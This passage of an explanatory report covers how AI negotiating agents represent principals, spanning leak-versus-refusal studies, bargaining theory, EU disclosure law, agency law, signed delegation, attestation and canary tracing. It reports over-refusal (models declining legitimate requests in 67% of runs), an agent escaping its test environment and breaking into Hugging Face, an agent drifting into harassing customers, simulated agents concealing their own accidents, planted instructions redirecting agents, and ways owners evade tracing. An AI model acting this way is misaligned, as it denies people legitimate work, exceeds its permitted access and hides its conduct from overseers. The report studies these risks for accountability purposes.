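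The leaks that remained after training came mainly from agents that added a supporting fact nobody had asked for. A counterparty trying to understand the principal relies on the same kind of detail. When people deal directly, they often reassure each other this way. A purchasing manager who mentions, unprompted, that finance is going through every contract that month gives the owner a reason not to take 41 cents personally.

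If an agent's messages look the same whatever its principal's private situation, they reveal almost nothing about whether the principal is hostile. We don't yet know how far loyalty training pushes agents towards such uniform messages. Huang and colleagues set out to hide listed facts, rather than a general attitude to the other side, and measured how well an opponent could recover those facts. An agent could in principle conceal the packing line while making clear that the company wants to keep its supplier.

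But even that reassurance can count as a failure. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) list "posture" among the ways an agent can let down its principal, meaning it signals that the principal is keen, rushed or flexible without stating any particular fact. In their example, an agent selling a used car remarks that the owner "seems pretty motivated". By this standard, the food company's agent should be careful about writing that the company values the relationship, because a supplier who believes it may ask for more.

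Loyal agents can also refuse too much. Three of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested failed their own principals by declining legitimate requests in 67% of runs, while leaking in only 3%. A supplier who asks such an agent an ordinary question could easily read the refusal as a snub. Li and Shi argue that agents can reduce leaks only by refusing more, and reduce refusals only by leaking more. Huang and colleagues' results on the same test weaken that claim, since training cut Qwen3 4B's unwarranted refusals from 42% to 11% and its leaks from 12% to 10%.

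Huang and colleagues allow a loyal agent to withhold information but not to lie. They put legal duties to disclose above loyalty and instructed their agents to be accurate. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. So the carton maker should expect a loyal agent to be uninformative more often than dishonest.

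### When a disclosed limit blocks the deal

A principal may also want the other side to know its agent's limit if that limit is tough. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way is to send an agent with instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. The other side then has to accept the agent's terms or go without a deal.

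Suppose a good costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer. Any price in between splits a gain of 60 between them. The seller tells its agent not to go below 80, and the buyer tells its agent not to go above 60. Both limits are stricter than the true reservation prices, since the seller would gain from any price above 40 and the buyer from any price below 100.

If neither side can check the other's instructions, the announced limits are *cheap talk*, meaning statements that anyone can make at no expense and nobody has to honour. Michael Katz's 1991 paper on unobservable contracts deals with this problem. Suppose a buyer hears "my agent can't go below 80". The buyer knows that a seller with a cost of 40 would be better off saying this while secretly telling the agent to accept 60, because refusing 60 would mean losing a profit of 20. A seller with a cost of 75 would say the same thing with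 more justification. The buyer can't tell the two sellers apart, and so has little reason to believe either.

Secret limits can still do harm if the agents obey them and can't consult anyone. For example, the seller's agent refuses 60, the buyer's agent refuses 80, and the negotiation ends. The buyer may think the seller's costs are above 60, and the seller may think the buyer values the good at less than 80. Both are wrong, but either principal can discover the mistake by loosening its instructions and trying again.

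Now suppose each side can verify the other's limit and neither can change its own. Disclosure stops them from misreading each other's refusals, but it costs the pair all 60 because no deal is possible. The table shows what the seller and the buyer gain in each case, assuming they settle at 70 when both are flexible.

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer fixes a limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | Seller 30, buyer 30 | Seller 20, buyer 40 |
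| Seller fixes a limit of 80 | Seller 40, buyer 20 | No deal: 0 each |

Each side does best by fixing a limit if the other stays flexible, and by staying flexible if the other fixes one. If they must choose at the same time, one equilibrium has each of them choosing at random. If the other side fixes its limit with probability q, fixing one's own earns 40(1 − q) on average, and staying flexible earns 30(1 − q) + 20q. These are equal when q is one third. Both sides then fix their limits one time in nine and get nothing, so the pair loses an average of 6.7 out of 60.

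If one side fixes its limit first and the other sees it in time, they avoid deadlock, but the first mover takes 40 of the 60. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry. Two AI agents could publish their limits within seconds of each other, before either principal has read anything. But a principal can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in a moment, so a counterparty should doubt that a limit is fixed unless something outside the principal's control prevents a change.

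A limit that the agent can't pass without approval is safer to disclose than one that nobody can pass. The agents in Liu's test have both: a price they may accept alone and a worse one they must never go beyond. They have to ask before accepting anything in between. If the seller disclosed only that its agent can't accept less than 80 without approval, the buyer's offer of 60 would lead the agent to ask the seller instead of ending the negotiation. The seller would still get a somewhat worse deal by disclosing the 80, because Liu's scripted counterparty also exploits the limit on what the agent may accept alone.

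A principal can sometimes be believed without verification if it is vague enough. Yang and Nyarko recall a result from economic theory: when two parties partly disagree about what should happen, a speaker may be able to convey the broad outline of what it knows but not the details. The food company and the carton maker disagree about price, but neither wants the packing line to stop for lack of boxes. The food company's claim "We need these soon" is therefore easier to believe than "we can't pay more than 41".

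### Confiding in a neutral model

Each side could instead disclose sensitive facts to an *information fiduciary*, a third party under legal or technical constraints that stop those facts from being used against either side. Yang and Nyarko had a language model, GPT-4.1, play this role in an experiment with 344 people in January 2026. Pairs of strangers negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each participant received $3 and a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement. The bonus didn't depend on beating the other person.

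In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, the model interviewed each person separately after they agreed. It could read the agreement and the chat but not their confidential instructions, so each person chose what private information to reveal. A second instance of the model then used both interviews to draft a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

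Principals can be candid more safely once the price is set. Before then, a buyer with an urgent product launch has to hide the date, or the seller will hold out for more. Afterwards, the seller can't use the date to reopen the price, and may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when competition would have passed the savings on to the buyer, compared with 94% of winning suppliers asked afterwards.

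Both people accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs, and both rejected it in only one. An earlier system that computed better deals from preferences stated in advance improved only 21 of 163 inefficient agreements. People who had dealt with the fiduciary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also thought the other person was more satisfied (5.99 against 5.64).

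The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals but added other terms, such as payment dates, help with transferring the domain and guarantees of ownership. Every proposal contained such terms, whereas only 16% of those pairs' own agreements had contained any terms besides price.

These results are weaker evidence of better deals than the acceptance rate suggests. Yang and Nyarko asked people how they felt but didn't measure what the new terms were worth to them. People may accept a few harmless clauses just because a neutral party suggests them. The control group also wasn't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction could have come from the attention of being interviewed.

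The method would help the carton maker less than it helped the teacher, because the owner has received an ultimatum and has no agreement to improve. A fiduciary could step in earlier and tell the two sides whether their limits overlap, but each side would then have a reason to give it a false limit, and Yang and Nyarko note that adding a mediator doesn't by itself make rational parties candid. The carton maker also sells to the same customer again next month, whereas the domain sale was a one-off. If the fiduciary adds a large bonus for delivery by Wednesday, the owner can guess why, and may remember it when they next discuss the price.

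People did all the negotiating in this experiment. If their agents had done it, each agent would also have had to decide what to disclose, and its principal might never have told it about the packing line.

### What European law requires agents to disclose

EU law now requires some disclosures whether or not the principal wants to make them. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to agents.

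The duty doesn't cover exchanges purely between machines. The guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, when nobody intends the output to reach a person. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, likewise lists direct communication with a natural person among the conditions for the duty. When a supplier's bidding agent sends a number to a buyer's agent, neither has to identify itself as an AI under this article.

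But an agent that may deal with people while doing its job, for instance when negotiating or concluding contracts, has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether a person will be on the other end, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever that is reasonably likely, even if the person represents a company. The carton maker's case is borderline, because one agent sent the ultimatum to another, which forwarded it to the owner. Since the agents write in prose and refer hard decisions to people, a cautious provider would assume that people will read their messages and would have the agent identify itself.

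The European Commission doesn't accept a notice that an agent is an AI if it is hidden in the terms and conditions or uses a vague word such as "assistant", which could describe a person. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though an agent should also answer truthfully if someone asks what it is.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. The article requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines add a duty to identify the person behind the agent, but they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As the guidelines describe it, this duty doesn't require the agent to reveal its mandate, its model or what its principal wants, so an ultimatum could comply fully and still leave most of the owner's original questions about it unanswered.

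Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. According to a press release from the European Commission (2026), systems that were on the market before August have had to comply since 2 December. If such marks survive in ordinary business messages, the carton maker's agent could use them to warn its owner that a model wrote the words "final offer", even when nothing in the wording shows it.

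### Whom an agent's offer binds

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with hidden principals. American law calls a principal *disclosed* if the other side knows who it is, *unidentified* if the other side knows only that the agent acts for someone, and *undisclosed* if the other side thinks the agent is dealing for itself. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that when an authorised agent names its principal, the contract is between the principal and the other side, and the agent is not a party to it. An agent who hides the principal's name or existence can itself be liable for the deal.

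That gives a human broker a good reason to name the client, but it doesn't give an AI agent one because, as Cheong and colleagues put it, an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A carton maker that ships boxes to an anonymous buying agent can't collect the money from the software. Riedl and Desai expect payment systems to solve much of this problem, since a seller usually wants a card or an account before it ships anything. They are less confident about promises made before any payment. Bots already book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, and when nobody turns up, the restaurant may not know whom to charge.

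Suppose the food company's agent offers 47 cents, two more than its mandate allows. The offer exceeds the agent's *actual authority*, which covers what the principal told it to do and anything else it can reasonably take the task to require. But the carton maker may be able to rely on *apparent authority*, which comes from the impression the principal has given outsiders. With a human buyer, a job title, an email signature and a purchase order can be enough. By the same reasoning, a food company that lets its agent send orders from the purchasing department's address would probably have to pay 47 cents.

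A human buyer who exceeded a limit might have to make up the difference, and the supplier could also sue the buyer personally for claiming authority the buyer didn't have. With an AI agent, the food company bears the loss unless its contract with the provider shifts it. Courts might not use agency law to reach this result. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly don't qualify as agents in the legal sense.

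The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025), from the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), more simply treats the system as a tool. It is a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated message is. If they haven't, the message is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The offer of 47 cents would therefore be attributed to the food company, though the Model Law leaves the consequences, including any defence of mistake, to other law.

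An optional article protects a principal from an agent's more unusual mistakes. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the principal couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. A carton maker probably couldn't rely on an offer of $4.70 a box, since any carton maker would recognize the mistake. An offer of 47 cents looks ordinary, so the food company would find it hard to get out of.

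Disclosing the mandate could change that. If the food company had told the carton maker that its agent couldn't go above 45 cents, the owner would know that 47 was a mistake and would have a weaker claim to it. The company would gain protection against its own agent, but it would reveal its price limit. It could keep the limit secret and still get part of that protection by disclosing only which subjects the agent may settle.

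The two firms could also write this into their supply contract, for example by agreeing that a message ending the account doesn't count until the purchasing manager confirms it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL, provides standard terms for firms that contract through automated systems, but the European Law Institute hadn't adopted the draft as of May. But if a firm disclaims everything its agent writes, suppliers have no reason to act on the agent's offers. Riedl and Desai observe that commerce through agents would almost vanish if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

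None of these rules depends on what the purchasing manager meant. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that a message can be attributed to a person who was unaware of it, without any finding about that person's state of mind. The drafters considered a rule on intention, under which a court might look at how someone had designed and used the system, but left the matter to judges. The manager didn't know about the five o'clock deadline, but that would not change whose message it was.

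Intention can also exist without any legal obligation. The manager may have decided to replace the carton maker in the spring and have no duty to say so, while the agent keeps sending friendly messages that don't commit the company to anything. If the carton maker's owner asks a lawyer whether the messages are binding, the answer won't reveal this plan.

Legal liability may still make some parts of a message more informative than others. A company that must honour its agent's prices loses money if the agent gets them wrong, so it has a strong reason to set price limits carefully and check that the agent obeys them. It has much less reason to check the tone, because a rude message rarely leads to a lawsuit.

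## What can be verified about the principal behind an agent

The law can hold the food company to its agent's offer only if the agent belongs to the food company. Anyone can set up an agent that introduces itself as a large buyer. Diplomats have long used documents to prove whom they represent. An ambassador presents credentials on arrival, and a negotiator who comes to conclude a treaty may have to show *full powers*. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines full powers as a document in which a state's competent authority names the person who may represent it in negotiating a treaty's text, adopting the text or agreeing to be bound by the treaty.

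Under Article 7 of the Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need full powers for any act in making a treaty. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without them, but ordinarily needs them to bind the government at home. States can also dispense with full powers if their practice shows that they mean to. Once a negotiator has shown proper powers, the government that sent them has little room to argue later that the signature didn't count.

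A government issues a document called "full powers" to authorize a representative to negotiate or sign a treaty. The other side can't learn from it what the government wants, because a state that intends to break the treaty within the year issues the same document as one that intends to keep it. Engineers are now building digital versions for AI agents, and most of these versions have the same limitation.

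### A signed delegation, step by step

South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), describe a way for outsiders to check three things: that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted what it is doing. For the food company, it could work like this:

1. The company creates a *private key*, which is a long secret number, and a matching *public key*, which it publishes. Its bank confirms that the public key belongs to the company.
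2. The agent gets its own pair of keys.
3. The company writes a short authorisation, such as "the agent with this public key may order up to 200,000 cartons from this supplier until six o'clock on Friday", and signs it with the company's private key. Nobody can produce that signature without the private key, but anyone can check it with the public one.
4. The agent writes an offer, signs it with its own key and attaches the authorisation.
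5. The carton maker's software checks both signatures and compares the offer with the quantity and expiry time in the authorisation. If anyone has altered a single character, a signature fails.
6. The software asks the food company's server whether the company has revoked the authorisation since signing it.

The ultimatum would pass all of these checks. It is an offer to buy cartons, for a permitted quantity, before Friday. The five o'clock deadline breaks no rule because the authorisation doesn't mention deadlines. The owner had never doubted that the message came from the food company's agent, and the checks would confirm it.

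The checks would matter more to a new supplier, but the agent's separate key matters even to an existing one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which an agent uses its user's login, and recommends access credentials that name both the user and the agent. If the purchasing manager gives the agent their own password, the ultimatum arrives from the manager's account, and the owner has no reason to suspect that a model chose the words. *Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards agency NIST, describes such password sharing as common and warns that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer.

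Stolen credentials are the other familiar weakness. NIST explains that many agents carry long-lived keys or *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. In the scheme above, a thief who copied the authorisation would also need the agent's private key. If the thief had both, the food company could revoke the authorisation, but only a supplier that checked for revocation would notice. A supplier that checked once a day could accept the thief's orders for up to 24 hours after the revocation. A short expiry time limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidance on protecting such tokens from misuse.

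Checking each offer separately can also miss orders that together exceed the authorised total. Suppose an agent is authorised to buy 200,000 cartons from any supplier and simultaneously orders 150,000 from each of two suppliers. Each supplier finds its order within the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the quantity in a central record before the agent receives a single-use credential. The same record would govern the buying company's human buyers, so a supplier could also learn whether the manager who authorised the agent had the power to do so.

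### Agent IDs and cards

A company's name doesn't identify which of its agents sent a message. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they proposed a separate ID for each running copy of a system. A model's name can't distinguish these copies because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release have identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If every supplier's and buyer's agent ran on the same model, proving which model an agent used wouldn't distinguish it from the others.

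A lasting ID would help the carton maker learn how an agent usually writes, by connecting today's message with earlier ones from the same agent. It would also help a hostile observer build a profile of the user, as the outsider in the experiment by Li and colleagues did from an agent's replies, because it shows which replies belong together. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, although it also expects counterparties to demand more information from IDs as agents take on more complex work. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that naming the user may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure. A carton order probably doesn't meet that standard, but a supplier needs to know who the customer is before extending 60 days' credit.

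Agent2Agent, an open protocol for messages between agents, has a basic form of identification called an *agent card*, a public file that lists an agent's name, skills and internet address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card need not name the organisation that provides the agent or carry a signature. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that both of the protocol's software kits can sign cards and check the signatures, so firms can already use signed cards.

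A valid signature shows that a card came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has altered it. But a card describes a software service, which may have many customers. A procurement-software firm could run one agent for forty food companies under one card, and the carton maker would need some other document to find out which company it is dealing with. Cards may also reveal more than a firm wants strangers to know. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed cards from which an agent could disclose only selected details, but a newer draft has since replaced it.

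### Payment mandates and official standards

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, covers authority in more detail. In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed record of an authorisation, which may be only part of what the principal told the agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away. The user first approves limits on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them together with the agent's public key. Once the agent has chosen the goods, the merchant signs a description of the basket. The agent then signs a final mandate containing a *hash* of that description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The merchant's software compares the fingerprints, tests the basket against each limit and returns a signed receipt.

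Ordinary code must do this checking, even if the merchant uses a language model for everything else, so an agent that persuades another agent still can't get approval for a basket that breaks a limit. The agent may not present a second set of limits until it has received a rejection for the first, which is meant to stop it from spending one authorisation twice. According to *Provable Authority*, Lan and colleagues have proposed enforcing single use more strictly, because copied mandates and simultaneous purchases can defeat the existing protections.

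These mandates cover the purchase but leave the preceding negotiation to other protocols. If the food company and the carton maker adopted AP2, the carton maker could verify an order at 44 cents, but not the threats and pleas the food company's agent wrote while negotiating that price.

Few firms had got that far by mid-2026. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's assessment from July, described adoption as being at the early pilot stage. In April, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance now has one working group on how users delegate to agents and another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, on payments. Visa announced live purchases by agents in July, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card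 specifications, has a framework out for comment that would show card companies what a consumer authorised an agent to do, which they don't routinely tell each other today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). In September, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction was unresolved.

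American officials are at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking companies how to identify agents and what information about them was essential, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In October, NIST published design principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project concentrates on agents inside an organisation, whereas the carton maker is dealing with one from outside. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might.

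McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that industry groups in Europe want to build on the EU's digital identity wallets. The two agents in the PhosAgro deal could already identify each other, but only through arrangements that one bank, Sber, provided.

Governments don't have a digital equivalent of full powers ready for their own agents either. In August, the American intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Article 7 also refers to a "person" who represents a state, so a government would have trouble using an AI agent to conclude a treaty under the existing rules.

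### Proof of what produced a message

A signature ties a message to a key, but the owner also wants to know how much of the message came from the model. *Remote attestation* could help. Some processors can hash the software they are running and sign the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash covered the model and its prompt, the carton maker could check that a stated model and prompt had produced the words "final offer".

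The owner could then have a testing firm run the same model with the same prompt a thousand times to measure how often it issues ultimatums, a rate the earlier Bayesian calculation had to assume. If attestation showed that the prompt contained nothing about tone or deadlines, and that nothing else from the purchasing manager had reached the model, the wording would carry no information about the manager. The owner's estimate of the chance of hostility would then return to its initial 20%.

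The food company would hesitate to show its whole prompt, which contains the 45-cent limit. It could publish a template and keep the figures private, with the hardware confirming that the prompt followed the template. But a model can also get instructions from outside the prompt. The prompt might read "be courteous and fair" while the supplier database the agent consults marks the carton maker "replace by March". To rule this out, the attestation would have to cover every document and message the model had read, which would expose a lot of private business to a supplier.

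Agent2Agent's cards and AP2's checks don't cover the model or the prompt, so a supplier can't expect evidence about either from an agent just because it complies with them. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform offers optional hardware monitoring of agents' identity, authority and access. This monitoring can help a firm control its own agents, but a counterparty needs evidence it can check from outside the firm.

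A *tamper-evident log* addresses what happened earlier in the exchange. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a hash of the i-th entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the running hash. The food company can't rewrite an earlier entry without changing every later h. If its agent sends the latest h with every message, the carton maker has the original values to compare against.

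After a dispute, the manager could open the log entries for that afternoon and show the owner that the instructions contained no deadline. This would be more convincing than an apology, because the manager couldn't have written the instructions afterwards. The company could keep the other entries private by revealing only their hashes. However, the log can't show instructions that nobody recorded, such as an order the manager gave by telephone, and a company that chooses which entries to open will choose those that make it look good.

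Mastercard introduced a system of this kind, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard calls it a tamper-proof log of actions users have authorised, and that it works with AP2. The specification is public, but it covers what an agent did with a user's authority, and the owner is asking about what the agent wrote without that authority.

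The food company might also want to prove that an offer is within its limit without revealing the limit. It can first commit itself by sending the carton maker

C = H(L, r)

where L is the limit and r is a long random number that the company keeps secret. Without r, the carton maker could hash every price from 1 to 100 cents and see which one matched C. (AP2 guards against a similar guessing attack by requiring a signature with a random element on the merchant's basket.) A *zero-knowledge proof* can then show that an offer is no higher than the L inside C, while revealing nothing else about L.

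This would have solved the problem of the agent that offered 47 cents. The agent couldn't have proved that 47 was within its limit, so the carton maker would have known not to rely on the offer, and the company would still have kept its limit secret. The agent should give such proofs only for offers it chooses to make. If it also answered questions about other prices, a supplier that knew the limit was one of 64 figures could find it with six questions.

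The same technique could test a claim that an offer is final. A buyer whose limit really is 41 cents reveals nothing new by proving it, since calling a 41-cent offer final already implies that limit. If these proofs were easy to produce and common, a supplier could disregard any "final" offer that came without one. The food company's agent couldn't have proved that its limit was 41, because its limit was 45. A manager who wanted to bluff could still set the limit to 41 for the afternoon and raise it the next morning, so the proof would show the agent's limit at the time but not the company's true reservation price.

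AP2 handles hidden limits more simply, by showing them to the firms that handle the payment. According to AP2, the merchant receives the mandate that covers the goods, while these firms receive a separate payment mandate, which can contain the user's budget. They can reject a payment that exceeds the budget without telling the merchant what the budget is. However, several companies still learn the user's budget, and the user has to trust them not to pass it on.

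### Tracing an agent after it has done harm

All these tools depend on a principal that agrees to identify itself. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) tried to find the account behind an agent that carries no identification. In one of their examples, a company tells its agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and ends up harassing customers, although nobody at the company wanted that. The customers can't tell who sent the messages, and the vendor that hosts the model has a record of the account but doesn't know about the harassment.

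To connect an agent to the account behind it, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team plants a *canary*, a distinctive signal that the agent will read. For example, it might reply to one of the agent's messages and mention a return code like RMA-7T4Q19. The authority then gives the code and the approximate time to the vendors, which search their logs from around that time to find the account whose agent received the code. Each vendor searches its own logs, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.

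When the agent's owner made no attempt to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation. Codes on web pages were sometimes lost because software summarised the page before the model saw it. Even when a language model did the summarising, more than 60% of the best-placed visible codes got through.

An owner who wants to stay hidden can remove anything that looks like a code. Against such owners, Chocron and colleagues used traits of the content itself as markers, such as a caller's mood or a habit of phrasing. For conversations, they drew a few patterns at random from a list of 30 and worked them into the messages. When they used five patterns and required the vendor to detect three, the method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others.

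That error rate is a serious problem when a vendor is busy. If 10,000 other conversations took place in the same few minutes, about 150 of them would match by chance, and any one match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one. A stricter setting, with six matches out of nine, found 79.0% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others. Among 10,000 conversations, that is still about 20 innocent accounts for one guilty one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a ranked list for investigators. A small language model wrote the conversations, so real ones might give different rates.

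Owners can evade detection if they know which patterns the test looks for. When an adversary rewrote every listed pattern it found, detection in the five-pattern test fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. With nine patterns, detection fell only from 100% to 84.7%, and the rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages. An agent that haggles over prices could hardly work with that many numbers missing. The surest way to avoid detection is to run a model on one's own computers, because then there is no vendor to ask.

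A successful trace leads to an account, which may belong to a procurement-software firm or a shell company rather than the principal. Even knowing who the principal is doesn't explain why the agent behaved as it did. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations, but nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations were connected. A trace might have identified OpenAI sooner, but it would not have ruled out a deliberate attack. Showing that the break-in was an accident required knowing what OpenAI had set the agent to do.

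### What remains to be inferred

A counterparty can be misled even though every check succeeds:

| What has gone wrong | What the checks still show | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied the company's signing key | The company authorised the agent | Revocation, or an order that the company doesn't recognise |
| The principal is a shell company | A registered company authorised the agent | Ownership records, or a request for payment in advance |
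| A planted instruction has redirected the agent | The right agent made a permitted offer | A log of everything the model read |
| The manager has given a secret second instruction | The disclosed authorisation is genuine | Conduct over several deals that doesn't fit it |
| The manager approved the terms without reading them | The manager approved the terms | A conversation with the manager |

The last case may become the most common. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex. Requiring more signatures can therefore make each one weaker evidence that the signer intended to approve the request.

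Identity, too, can be only partly verified. A signature identifies a key, and a bank or registry connects the key to a name. If that name belongs to a newly registered company, the other side still has to infer whether someone it knows is behind the company, much as it has to infer what that person wants.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity systems now being built will show who is making a request but not whether to accept it. AP2's designers claim more for their system. They list "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among their principles and describe a signed mandate as proof of what the user intended. They have a point for simple purchases. Someone who signs for "running shoes, under $100, by Friday" has stated an intention, and the shop doesn't need to know anything more about what that person wants.

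Even then, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how it does this. The signature proves that the user accepted the agent's version. The Anthropic employee whose agent bought him a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned might well have signed for "a snowboard" beforehand.

The carton maker's owner wants to know whether the food company means to keep its supplier, which a mandate would not normally state. The company could add the sentence "we value this supplier and intend to stay" and sign it. The signature would prove that the company had made the statement, but a company that planned to leave could sign it too. The company may not even have a single intention to verify. The purchasing manager may want to keep the carton maker while the finance department wants whoever is cheapest, and the signature will come from whichever of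 them holds the signing key.

Verified facts can still improve the owner's guess. After the ultimatum, an owner who allowed for the model's habits put the chance of hostility at 28%. Suppose the food company now shows a signed authorisation that forbids its agent to drop the carton maker, and that 60% of cooperative companies and 15% of hostile ones would sign such a clause. The chance of hostility falls to about 9%. But once hostile companies notice that the clause reassures suppliers, they have every reason to sign it, because a manager can still drop the supplier in person. If they sign it as often as cooperative companies do, the chance of hostility goes back to 28%.

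A signed promise to buy boxes for the next twelve months, with a penalty for leaving early, would be harder to imitate. If 40% of cooperative companies and 2% of hostile ones would sign such a promise, the chance that a company that signs is hostile falls to about 2%. The owner would also have less need to know the company's intentions, because the penalty would cover part of the loss from a wrong guess.

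## Correcting a misreading through the principals themselves

The carton maker's owner has an option that needs no signatures or hashes, which is to phone the purchasing manager and ask about the deadline. If the manager replies "What deadline?", a minute's conversation may settle what a dozen verified messages could not. People who clear up a misunderstanding usually go through six steps, and each can fail when only their agents talk:

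1. **Somebody notices a surprising act.** After six years of routine reorders, an ultimatum stands out to the owner. An agent may treat a low offer with a deadline as ordinary bargaining and flag nothing. The manager can't notice it without reading the messages.
2. **The injured side pauses.** The owner can wait a day before cutting the food company's credit. An agent with a rule to match hard terms will answer in seconds.
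3. **It asks whether the other side meant it.** The carton maker's agent can ask, but its question goes to the agent that wrote the ultimatum.
4. **The principal answers.** The food company's agent has to pass the question on and wait, but it may answer by itself instead. In Payne's simulated crises, models that knew about their own accidents never mentioned them.
5. **The injured side decides whether to believe the answer.** "The manager confirms that this was an error" is a sentence an agent can write whether or not it has asked the manager.
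6. **They resume.** The owner restores the 60 days' credit, and the manager changes the agent's instructions so that the same message doesn't arrive next month. Agents may settle the price but leave other precautions in place, such as a deposit or a second supplier, because nobody told them that these were part of the quarrel.

The principals therefore need a way to reach each other that doesn't pass through their agents, and some reason to believe what they hear.

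### Why "that was unintended" needs support

A hostile food company would also call the deadline a mistake, since saying so is easy and keeps the boxes coming. Suppose every cooperative company would say it, and so would 80% of hostile ones. An owner who put the chance of hostility at 28% after the ultimatum should then lower it only to about 24%.

Even when lying carries no penalty, a statement of intention is some evidence if both sides have reasons to cooperate. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, ran a repeated game in which errors sometimes changed the players' moves, and let players tell each other which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were lower. Arechar and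 colleagues conclude that such messages help only people who already have a selfish reason to cooperate. The owner should therefore believe "that was a mistake" more readily from a customer who will need boxes for years than from one placing a single order. An agent speaking for the purchasing manager, unlike the players, may also not know what the manager intended.

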